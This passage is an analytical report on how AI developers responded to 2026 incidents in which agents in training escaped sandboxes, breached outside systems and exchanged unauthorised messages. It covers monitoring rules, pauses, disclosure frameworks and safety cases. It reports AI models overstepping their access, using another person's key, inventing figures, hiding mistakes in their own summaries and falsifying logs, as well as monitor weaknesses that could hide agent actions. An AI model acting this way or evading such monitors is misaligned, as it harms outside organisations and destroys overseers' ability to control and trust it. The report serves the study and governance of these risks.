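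OpenAI emphasized that the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR's investigators concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked. If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack. METR also found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts, whereas OpenAI had seen no tampering that affected the logs its graders and monitors used. Developers should keep those logs where the tested agents cannot reach them.

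METR focused on July 7 to 13 and did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response. The dates of the missed warnings therefore come only from OpenAI. METR also had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including whether particular training runs caused the behavior, could take weeks or months.

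The published numbers can't be combined into a single incident rate. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. Both figures describe the same fault at the same contractor, but they differ by a factor of about 2,500 because Anthropic counted different things. A meaningful rate would include only runs in environments that were actually connected to the internet.

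AISI's figure of 10 in 122 runs (8%) is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10, out of the 43 runs it took part in (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Runs at OpenAI were not independent either, because agents drew others into the attack.

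After the first two companies disclosed incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More disclosures followed, but several involved Irregular's environments, so there were fewer independent mistakes than announcements. The announcements may also leave out some intrusions. Anthropic found its four only by searching old records, and a developer that doesn't search its own could miss similar ones.

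## What a response policy contains, before and after the incidents

A response policy should settle in advance when an alert is reason to stop a test run. On June 27, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, on-call staff traced an alert to the right test run but advised that the run could continue, and nobody stopped it.

A response policy needs separate rules for test results that cross a threshold and for incidents. A high test score shows what a model could do, usually before it has harmed anyone, so the developer can stop training and study the model for days or weeks. During an incident, responders may have only minutes to act, evidence can disappear, and people outside the company may need a warning. An incident can also reveal a capability. For example, an agent that breaks out of its test environment has demonstrated a hacking ability, so the developer should repeat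 the capability tests even if the last score was low.

### A plan for models already in use

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts long-standing methods of planning for cybersecurity incidents to AI. Deployment corrections are restrictions that a developer places on a model after release. The developer can ban particular users, limit how many prompts they send, filter the model's answers, prohibit high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. A company whose only option was a shutdown would hesitate to act on weak evidence, because a shutdown could break its customers' products. With milder options, it can act sooner.

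The process has four stages. During preparation, the developer works out how a catastrophe could happen, decides what evidence will trigger a response, and assigns roles. It then monitors the model and sorts the alerts. If an alert is real, the developer restricts the model, limits the damage, and fixes the cause. Finally, it decides whether to restore service and studies why its earlier precautions failed.

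O'Brien and colleagues illustrated this with an invented emergency. At 1 a.m., a model begins hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power for its own task. When more than 3% of its responses are unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security staff have concluded that someone hacked the system, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The response plan allows the team leader to order a full shutdown without them. The staff discover only afterward that the model itself was responsible. If the plan had required them to find the cause first, the model would have kept running while they investigated.

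The proposal covers released models that the developer still controls. It cannot help with weights that anyone can download, and it does not address training. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests or training, when there are no customers to ban. Stopping is easier then in one respect, because a developer can halt its own run without cutting off a hospital that depends on the model.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published about two months later, called for safety drills at least once a year so that staff would practice responding to fast-moving emergencies. The 2025 version gave drills a lower priority.

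### The components

The invented company's response policy described what to do after a high test score but mentioned escapes only briefly. A fuller version could look like this:

| Component | A model solves 50 or more tasks | An agent gets out of its test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automatic scoring at each checkpoint | Monitors on reasoning and network traffic, staff reports, and a contact address for outsiders |
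| Severity | Alert at 50 tasks; presumed dangerous at 70 | Minor if a barrier stopped it; serious if it reached another system; severe if it affected outsiders or copied weights |
| Who can stop work | The head of testing | Anyone on call |
| Time limit | One day to inform the named executive | 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or the run stops |
| Containment | Training stops; a dozen engineers keep access to the weights | All runs of related models stop; staff cut network access and cancel passwords and keys |
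| Records | The checkpoint, prompts and transcripts | Copies of logs and disks, made before anyone rebuilds a machine |
| Notice | The board and the outside specialists | Affected organizations within 24 hours; authorities by the legal deadline |
| Cause | Why the score exceeded the forecast | Why it happened, and why earlier checks missed it |
| Resuming | Specialists find the model below the threshold, or stronger safeguards are working | Staff have closed the known routes, and testers have spent a week looking for others |
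| Rehearsal | Once a year | Twice a year, once at night |

Staff have to judge severity quickly, and the purpose of a test can mislead them. O'Brien and colleagues distinguished real incidents and false alarms from "benign positives", in which a monitor correctly detects something the company has approved, such as a practice attack. The June 27 alert concerned agents scanning OpenAI's research network, and the responders linked it to a hacking evaluation. They may have treated a real incident as part of the test. To prevent this, a policy can list the systems each test may touch and treat contact with any other system as an incident.

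Many people should have the authority to stop work. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the line can pull to halt production. Restarting can require more people to agree. When a participant in a vaccine trial falls seriously ill, either the company or an independent safety board can pause the trial. The board then investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review its recommendation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. People can stop work quickly on thin evidence under this arrangement because someone with less stake in the outcome checks the evidence before work resumes.

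Once containment has limited the immediate damage, remediation removes the cause. Disabling a user's account may contain an attempt to design a pathogen, but the developer must still change the model or its filters so that the next user who tries also fails. Responders also have to preserve evidence. OpenAI said that on July 5 staff took the compromised package service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Access can continue after such a cleanup if responders overlook a key. Axios reported that in another test run, a model found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.

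Developers should also notify anyone who can fix the underlying fault. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw in the package service to JFrog, the software's maker. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers also warn competitors if similar models might fail in the same way. They advised contacting customers with safety-critical systems first, and writing exceptions into service contracts so that a company that had promised constant availability would not be under pressure to restore a dangerous model.

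Even a good list of scenarios will miss something. Staff therefore need training for unfamiliar problems that covers general severity levels, temporary measures they can take while investigating, and who to call next.

### OpenAI's plan in May 2026

OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the July attack. It summarized the plan in its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, two days after its agents first reached the internet through the package service.

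The summary covers detection well. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, or a review of activity on and off its platforms. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the incident and determine its cause, scope and impact. OpenAI then works on longer-term repairs and checks whether it must report the incident to the authorities.

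The public summary does not specify who can halt a run or how quickly, and it includes no severity levels or conditions for resuming. After an investigation, OpenAI "may" review the lessons "if needed". The full plan may be stricter. But one team noticed the agents' messages in May, and the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about them in July, which suggests that either the plan or its use had gaps.

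OpenAI's separate plan for cybersecurity incidents may have added to the confusion, because the agents' behavior fit both plans. A network scan looks like a security problem, while unauthorized messages between agents look like a problem with the model's behavior. If different staff handle each kind of problem, neither group may see the whole pattern. OpenAI has not said that this happened, but it promised in its August technical report to centralize incident response, and it has acknowledged that it could have reacted faster to some early signals.

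### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) sets out new rules. Small automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system detects suspicious activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

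The second deadline matters most because it makes stopping the default. Under the August rule, a run stops unless someone can show that nothing is wrong, whereas on June 27 the run continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. The June responders could not have shown that nothing was wrong, because they had already confirmed that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. Faster detection alone would have given them the same facts earlier but still left them to decide whether to stop the run.

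The rules apply to all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Earlier monitoring left out some of this work, including the July evaluation. Weaker models can still fall outside the rules, although an agent does not need exceptional ability to use a connection that someone has left open.

An hour may also be too long. At 10 gigabits per second, an agent could send a one-terabyte file of model weights out of the company in about 13 minutes. O'Brien and colleagues recommended considering automatic responses where humans would be too slow, and gave the theft of weights as an example of irreversible damage. A developer could have the connection cut automatically whenever a machine holding weights starts sending unusual amounts of data, and leave less urgent decisions to staff.

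OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July, though by then it already knew what to look for. According to Business Today, in the replay the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had taken the full 30 minutes to decide, they would still have had over 29 hours before the breach.

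The escape of September 20 was a better test because nobody had planned it. A model in training exploited a configuration error in the system that translates website names into network addresses. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, Business Today reported, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were on the internet. The faster detection in September is encouraging, but it is only one case.

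### False alarms and computing costs

OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computation the model uses to produce its answers and actions, called inference, though the figure varies considerably between types of work. If inference accounts for 60% of the computing in a 50-day RL run, monitoring adds 12% to the total, or six days on the same number of chips. A developer can plan for this substantial addition, but not for an investigation that stops all its runs without warning.

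False alarms may be the harder problem to control. Suppose the monitors watch 100,000 agent runs a day and wrongly issue a highest-priority alert for one harmless run in 1,000. Staff would receive 100 false alarms a day, or one about every 14 minutes, and would usually have two 30-minute deadlines running at once. If they cleared 90% within 30 minutes, they would still have to pause ten harmless runs a day. Reducing the error rate to one in 10,000 would mean ten false alarms and one unnecessary pause a day.

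Tired staff may start to assume that every alert is false. O'Brien and colleagues called this problem alert fatigue and suggested several grades of alert, with a low bar for mild responses and a high one for a shutdown. In training, a weak signal could cut one agent's network access, while several related signals could stop every run of the model. Staff should also record both false alerts and missed incidents, because tracking only the false alerts will tempt them to make the monitors less sensitive.

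Monitoring also affects customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that similar monitoring of the company's next model could mistakenly stop legitimate work, especially long tasks. ChatGPT users might be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task submitted through the programming interface would stop.

### Astra and the pauses of the summer

While OpenAI was investigating the July incident, a test result triggered a different response. The company was preparing to release a model called Astra. On the night of August 6, after several days of evaluations, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds.

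OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, and planned to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

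| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Pauses research runs in which frontier models can execute code or use tools that could reach the internet |
| August 7 | Pauses Astra work that does not meet the new security requirements |
| By August 18 | Has paused RL training of its latest models intended for release for two weeks; keeps its largest planned RL run on hold |
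| August 28 | Starts the large run again |
| September 1 | Rates Astra as Critical; still holds back some smaller experimental runs |
| September 20 | Stops a run after a model reaches the internet, leading to a wider pause |
| October 1 | Resumes RL training and internal use of its frontier models |

OpenAI restricted Astra before it had proof that the model met the Critical threshold. It reached that conclusion on September 1, 25 days after announcing that it could not rule this out. If it had waited until then to act, it would have developed a Critical model under ordinary controls for more than three weeks. In the meantime, it looked for stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra discovered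 and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

OpenAI continued the Astra work that met its new requirements rather than halting all of it. Under its 2025 framework, it had promised to stop developing any Critical model until it had worked out the necessary safeguards. Continuing was consistent with that promise only if the new requirements were those safeguards. OpenAI's public description lists the kinds of controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, but gives too little detail for an outsider to judge whether they were sufficient.

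For the large RL run, OpenAI gave three conditions in general terms: it would use smaller runs to study the models' behavior, check that its safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run ten days later, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. It did not publish a score the smaller runs had to achieve or name anyone outside the company who had to agree.

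Some of its evidence came from a test modeled on the July incident. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not state the number of tests in its announcement. If there were 100, a model that attacked 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never attacking. Astra might also have avoided attacking because it recognized that it was being tested.

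OpenAI used part of the delay productively, as Shevlane and colleagues had recommended, by moving safety and alignment work to the secured systems first. It still reported great cost and delays to its research.

After finding incidents in its own tests, Anthropic also halted external cyberattack evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31.

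### Ending the September pause

Closing a known hole is a poor condition for resuming, as the July response showed when agents found another about a day after the tests restarted. In September OpenAI kept its most advanced training paused for 11 days and used teams of AI agents to search for other ways out.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents discovered unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. They could also communicate with agents that OpenAI had tried to keep separate. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training.

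This was a much better test of readiness than the one in July, but OpenAI's conclusion was still limited. According to The Tribune, the company had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There could still be a difficult way to get online unnoticed, or an easy way that the monitors would detect. In the second case, safety would depend on staff responding in time.

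An outside review gave a further reason for caution. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI told the two organizations that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

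OpenAI itself designed the repairs, tested them with its own agents and decided that training could resume. Its staff know the systems best, and waiting for outsiders could have extended the pause. But employees who want their project to continue may interpret an ambiguous result favorably. The 30-minute rule has a similar weakness, because the research team helps decide whether an alert is false. A policy can let researchers explain what an agent was doing but have someone outside the project decide whether to continue. For a longer pause, the company could arrange for outside testers in advance, so that their review takes days instead of weeks.

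### Disclosing incidents voluntarily

OpenAI promised disclosure rules after outsiders revealed an incident involving its agents. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that people had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. The next day, September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

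It published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, together with reports on six other cases. Misalignment here means behavior that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

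| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, for example with possible notice to third parties | None |

The six cases show how much sooner OpenAI would have to publish if the clock started at discovery. One model hid mistakes by inserting instructions into summaries of its own work. Another could not find the earnings figures a user wanted, so it used someone else's access key without permission and then invented the numbers. The discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* include May 25, July 9 and August 9, so OpenAI took between 38 and 114 days to publish these cases. With a clock that started at discovery, the July 9 case, for example, would have been due by July 17 on the fastest track or July 27 on the second. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses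 new AI misalignment incidents* dates another case to October 2025, when a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. The public learned of this about 11 months later.

OpenAI will now publish some reports before it has fully corrected the behavior they describe. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the reports include what happened, any harm and how staff discovered the problem. Other developers can use these details to look for the same fault in their own models. The reports cannot show how common such behavior is, as OpenAI warned, because it chooses which cases to publish.

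That choice is the main weakness of the framework. The company had not yet set objective criteria for disclosure and planned to develop them with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. An employee can flag an embarrassing case, but colleagues who want to protect the company's reputation can decide not to publish it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, treats the reporter's anonymity and the actions that follow a report as separate design choices. An outside channel for anonymous reports would make it harder for a company to hide a case.

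The most serious incidents also have no deadline. OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face attack on the third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Complex investigations need time, and publishing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, but a company can announce that an incident occurred without explaining how to repeat it. Legal duties to inform authorities may apply in the meantime, but they do not guarantee that the public will be told.

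The Straits Times reported that by October 23, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity involving its agents. These private notices let recipients check their own systems. For the third track, OpenAI could add a short public notice within 12 business days and an update every four weeks, the interval the European code already uses for unresolved incidents.

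## Safety documents, delays and shared limits, September to December 2026

OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies only after a model has acted suspiciously. On September 28, 2026, eight days after an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI published guidelines on what its staff should do before an RL run begins. In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, and the heads of both companies proposed industry-wide limits.

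### OpenAI's guidelines for RL runs

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training team writes structured safety documentation before it starts or continues any frontier RL run. The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

The alignment section explains how the team will avoid rewarding bad behavior. AI agents and human reviewers check the training tasks for faults, and staff adjust the automatic graders to penalize cheating. According to The Indian Express, developers should also track whether the model recognizes when it is being tested and set blocking thresholds for this. The graders should not have access to the model's written reasoning. If they penalized suspicious reasoning, the model could learn to leave it out, and monitors would lose some of their best evidence.

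To test containment, the team attacks its own sandbox with checkpoints from frontier runs. It also attacks every service the model could access during training, which would have included the shared package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in July. Transcripts go into storage that nobody can edit. The monitors should catch as many known kinds of misbehavior as possible. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

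The decision to train then goes through five steps:

1. The training team completes the safety documentation.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
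4. Internal oversight bodies can read the documentation, and auditors get enough access to check whether its claims are true.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

The leaders responsible for a run also answer for the safety documentation and any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, so that they can remove its influence if it has written training data or graded another model's answers.

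The plan to pause addresses one of the worst mistakes of the summer. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the package service after finding that agents had taken control of it, and soon resumed testing. Under the guidelines, the discovery would have invalidated the argument that the sandbox isolated the agents, and the team would have had to stop every run that relied on that sandbox until they had a new argument.

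thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would make a sufficient case for much more advanced AI. He wanted an attempted escape to count as an incident even if a barrier stopped it or the model gave up. He also suggested giving vetoes to the board and to technical staff, because the three named reviewers all come from the same level of management.

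Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, had a more basic objection. He thought OpenAI assumed the training must happen and promised only to minimize incidents, when it should train only if it could guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. thezvi was willing to accept some damage as long as OpenAI could pay for it and did. A safety document should specify which of these two standards the run has to meet before anyone argues that it does.

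### What is in force and what is planned

OpenAI said in September that it was already implementing the recommendations and expected to revise them. They covered only RL training, and the company was still writing a framework to codify them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, extends the approach to deployment. A model starts in the research stage, where OpenAI trains and tests it in sandboxes. It needs a safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. During training, when OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It relies more on alignment and other controls as the model gains access to real systems.

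The review before internal deployment meets a request that METR made in 2025. But pretraining belongs to the research stage, so starting a new pretraining run does not require a review.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Safety review before internal or external deployment | In force, according to OpenAI in November |
| Safety cases | Introduced by November, according to OpenAI |
| Dissenting report, individual vetoes and auditor access | Recommended in September, when OpenAI was starting to apply the guidelines |
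| A framework that codifies the guidelines | In preparation in September |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants | A long-term aim |

Oversight from outside the research staff remains partly optional. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" examine these decisions.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

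OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the Astra model it had rated Critical for cyberattacks. According to thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or had not done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

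OpenAI held back this model because of how it tended to behave, whereas it had restricted Astra in August because of its capabilities. A plan that tested only capabilities would have given the company no reason to stop. Not all the training was wasted, because OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further RL runs.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal business, since users would not have liked the model. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a dangerous model that customers wanted. If a developer compares each model's honesty only with its predecessor's, small losses can add up, so it also needs a fixed minimum.

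### Whether a safety case can come before the model

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because complex behavior emerges at each new level of ability.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A system is safe enough, in their sense, if it poses no unacceptable risk. They counted design, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development, so the idea can apply to a training run, although they wrote mainly with deployment in mind.

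In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. Their definition of a safety case requires an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer can hardly make that argument before pretraining, when it has a budget, a dataset and some forecasts but no system to examine, and may not yet know who will use the model or for what. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can argue about a particular design and the conditions in which it will fly.

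It can make a narrower argument, that it is acceptably safe to train as far as the next checkpoint under stated controls. The invented company tests its new model for the first time when the run matches the old model's effective compute. Before the run starts, it could offer this evidence:

- At the first checkpoint, the new model should be about as capable as the old one, which solved 30 of the 100 hacking tasks.
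- The training machines have no route to the internet, and testers failed to open one.
- The old model tried to escape from the sandbox 300 times and never succeeded.
- Testers posing as dishonest employees could not copy a dummy file of weights.

The 300 failed escape attempts cannot quite rule out a true success rate of 1%. At that rate, 100,000 agent runs could produce 1,000 escapes every day. The company would need about 300,000 attempts without an escape to show by testing alone that fewer than one in 100,000 succeeds. It therefore has to rely more on the system's design, such as the absence of any network route, and use the attempts to look for mistakes in that design.

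Adding barriers helps if they fail independently. Three barriers that each fail once in 100 runs would all fail together once in a million, or about once every ten days at 100,000 runs a day. This calculation doesn't hold if one cause can disable several barriers. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a single software setting switched off both the filters and the logs. The writer of a dissenting report should look for such connections first, because a team that built each barrier separately may overlook them.

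Nobody can collect evidence about the new model's behavior before it exists, whereas staff preparing an RL run can already test the pretrained model. A safety case can justify starting a pretraining run, but the developer has to extend it with new evidence at each checkpoint.

### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

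OpenAI's summer pauses affected RL training and work with existing models, whereas Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, before the model had weights that could be stolen. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company is using the time to strengthen the protection of its weights and improve alignment. It has begun to require special computing clusters with tightly restricted access for its most sensitive training and is revising its RL environments and pretraining data. Smaller research projects continue.

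Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were following. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

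A six-week delay may hold back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded on November 5 that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been the year before. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1.3 to three times, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Outsiders also cannot fully check it. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had redacted a lot, partly to avoid showing others how to go faster.

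Anthropic's policy did not clearly require the delay. Constantin reports that a few weeks earlier the company had said it met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. Meeting that threshold makes Anthropic's two conditional promises to delay relevant, but both also depend on its competitors.

Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in a stock-market filing on October 26, when it told investors that it was postponing the pretraining of a new model by more than a month. The blogger still accepted that the company had really postponed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

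That answers the suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay, but not the complaint about the missing standard, because "satisfied with its progress" could mean almost anything. Anthropic could write down its conditions for starting, for example that testers spend two weeks trying to copy a dummy set of weights and fail. It could give the conditions to an outside evaluator before January, even if it doesn't publish the details.

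### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. During this time, staff may use the model for safety and security research if the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment, and it could become longer.

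The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own design and training and build their successors. In its full form, humans take no part. Amodei wrote that AI could not yet do this but might be able to soon. He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it affects the next one.

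If a company's researchers keep using the old model during a wait of W days, and the new model would let them work s times as fast, the wait sets the company back W × (1 − 1/s) days. The work they do during the wait would have taken only W/s days with the new model.

| Gain in research speed from the new model | Days lost with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
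| 1.1x | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.26x | 3 | 12 | 19 |
| 2x | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 10x | 13 | 54 | 81 |

If the doubling that METR measured had come from three successive models, each would have raised the speed by about 26%, as in the second row. A 14-day wait would then have delayed Anthropic by three days per model. Such a wait restrains a company more as its models get better at research, as it should.

If each model helps build the next, a 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait up to six, and a 90-day wait up to four. Training time would lower these numbers, but two weeks is a weak limit if AI systems ever build their successors quickly.

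The rule also depends on how Anthropic separates safety research from capabilities research. A better way to find faults in training data can make the next model both safer and more capable, so the company could reasonably classify that work as either. Tech Trenches complained that nobody checks the 14-day wait or publishes a log of the tasks the model performed. A stricter rule would also cover checkpoints, because a nearly finished model can help researchers before training ends and the wait begins.

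### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could check both the delay and the waiting period. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to that of its own staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The researchers have company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

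METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. At the lowest, organizations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic compared the system to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Unlike bank regulators, which can impose penalties, METR can only publish what it finds.

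OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement in the summer, and in November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the summer arrangement, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the November agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July 21 to August 11 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November |
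|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | One from each organization | Six, for four months |
| Subject | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI's monitoring system | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report | Two reports |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories set in advance; METR may say whether it considers them justified | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose this | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

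The November agreements directly cover parts of OpenAI's training process. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest RL run so far, and Transluce will examine alignment tests and safety case documents for six weeks. This may let outsiders compare the documents with the evidence behind them.

On September 12, Altman had promised employee-level access, and thezvi argued that these agreements provided much less. They are short, and they limit whom the evaluators can talk to. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase.

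A dispute over three dismissed employees makes openness harder to judge. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of giving an outside researcher secret details of model designs. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation.

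Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the case could still make employees more cautious about writing a blunt dissenting report or talking frankly to an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this risk by sending every dissenting report directly to the board's safety committee and stating in writing what its staff may tell evaluators.

### The proposals for the whole industry

Amodei argued that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves completely. He proposed five principles for a law that would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

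- Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or an organization it licenses, tests models and audits companies. The authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.
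- A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency can extend the wait.
- The authorities can block training or deployment if a model reaches a certain level of ability without matching safety and security.

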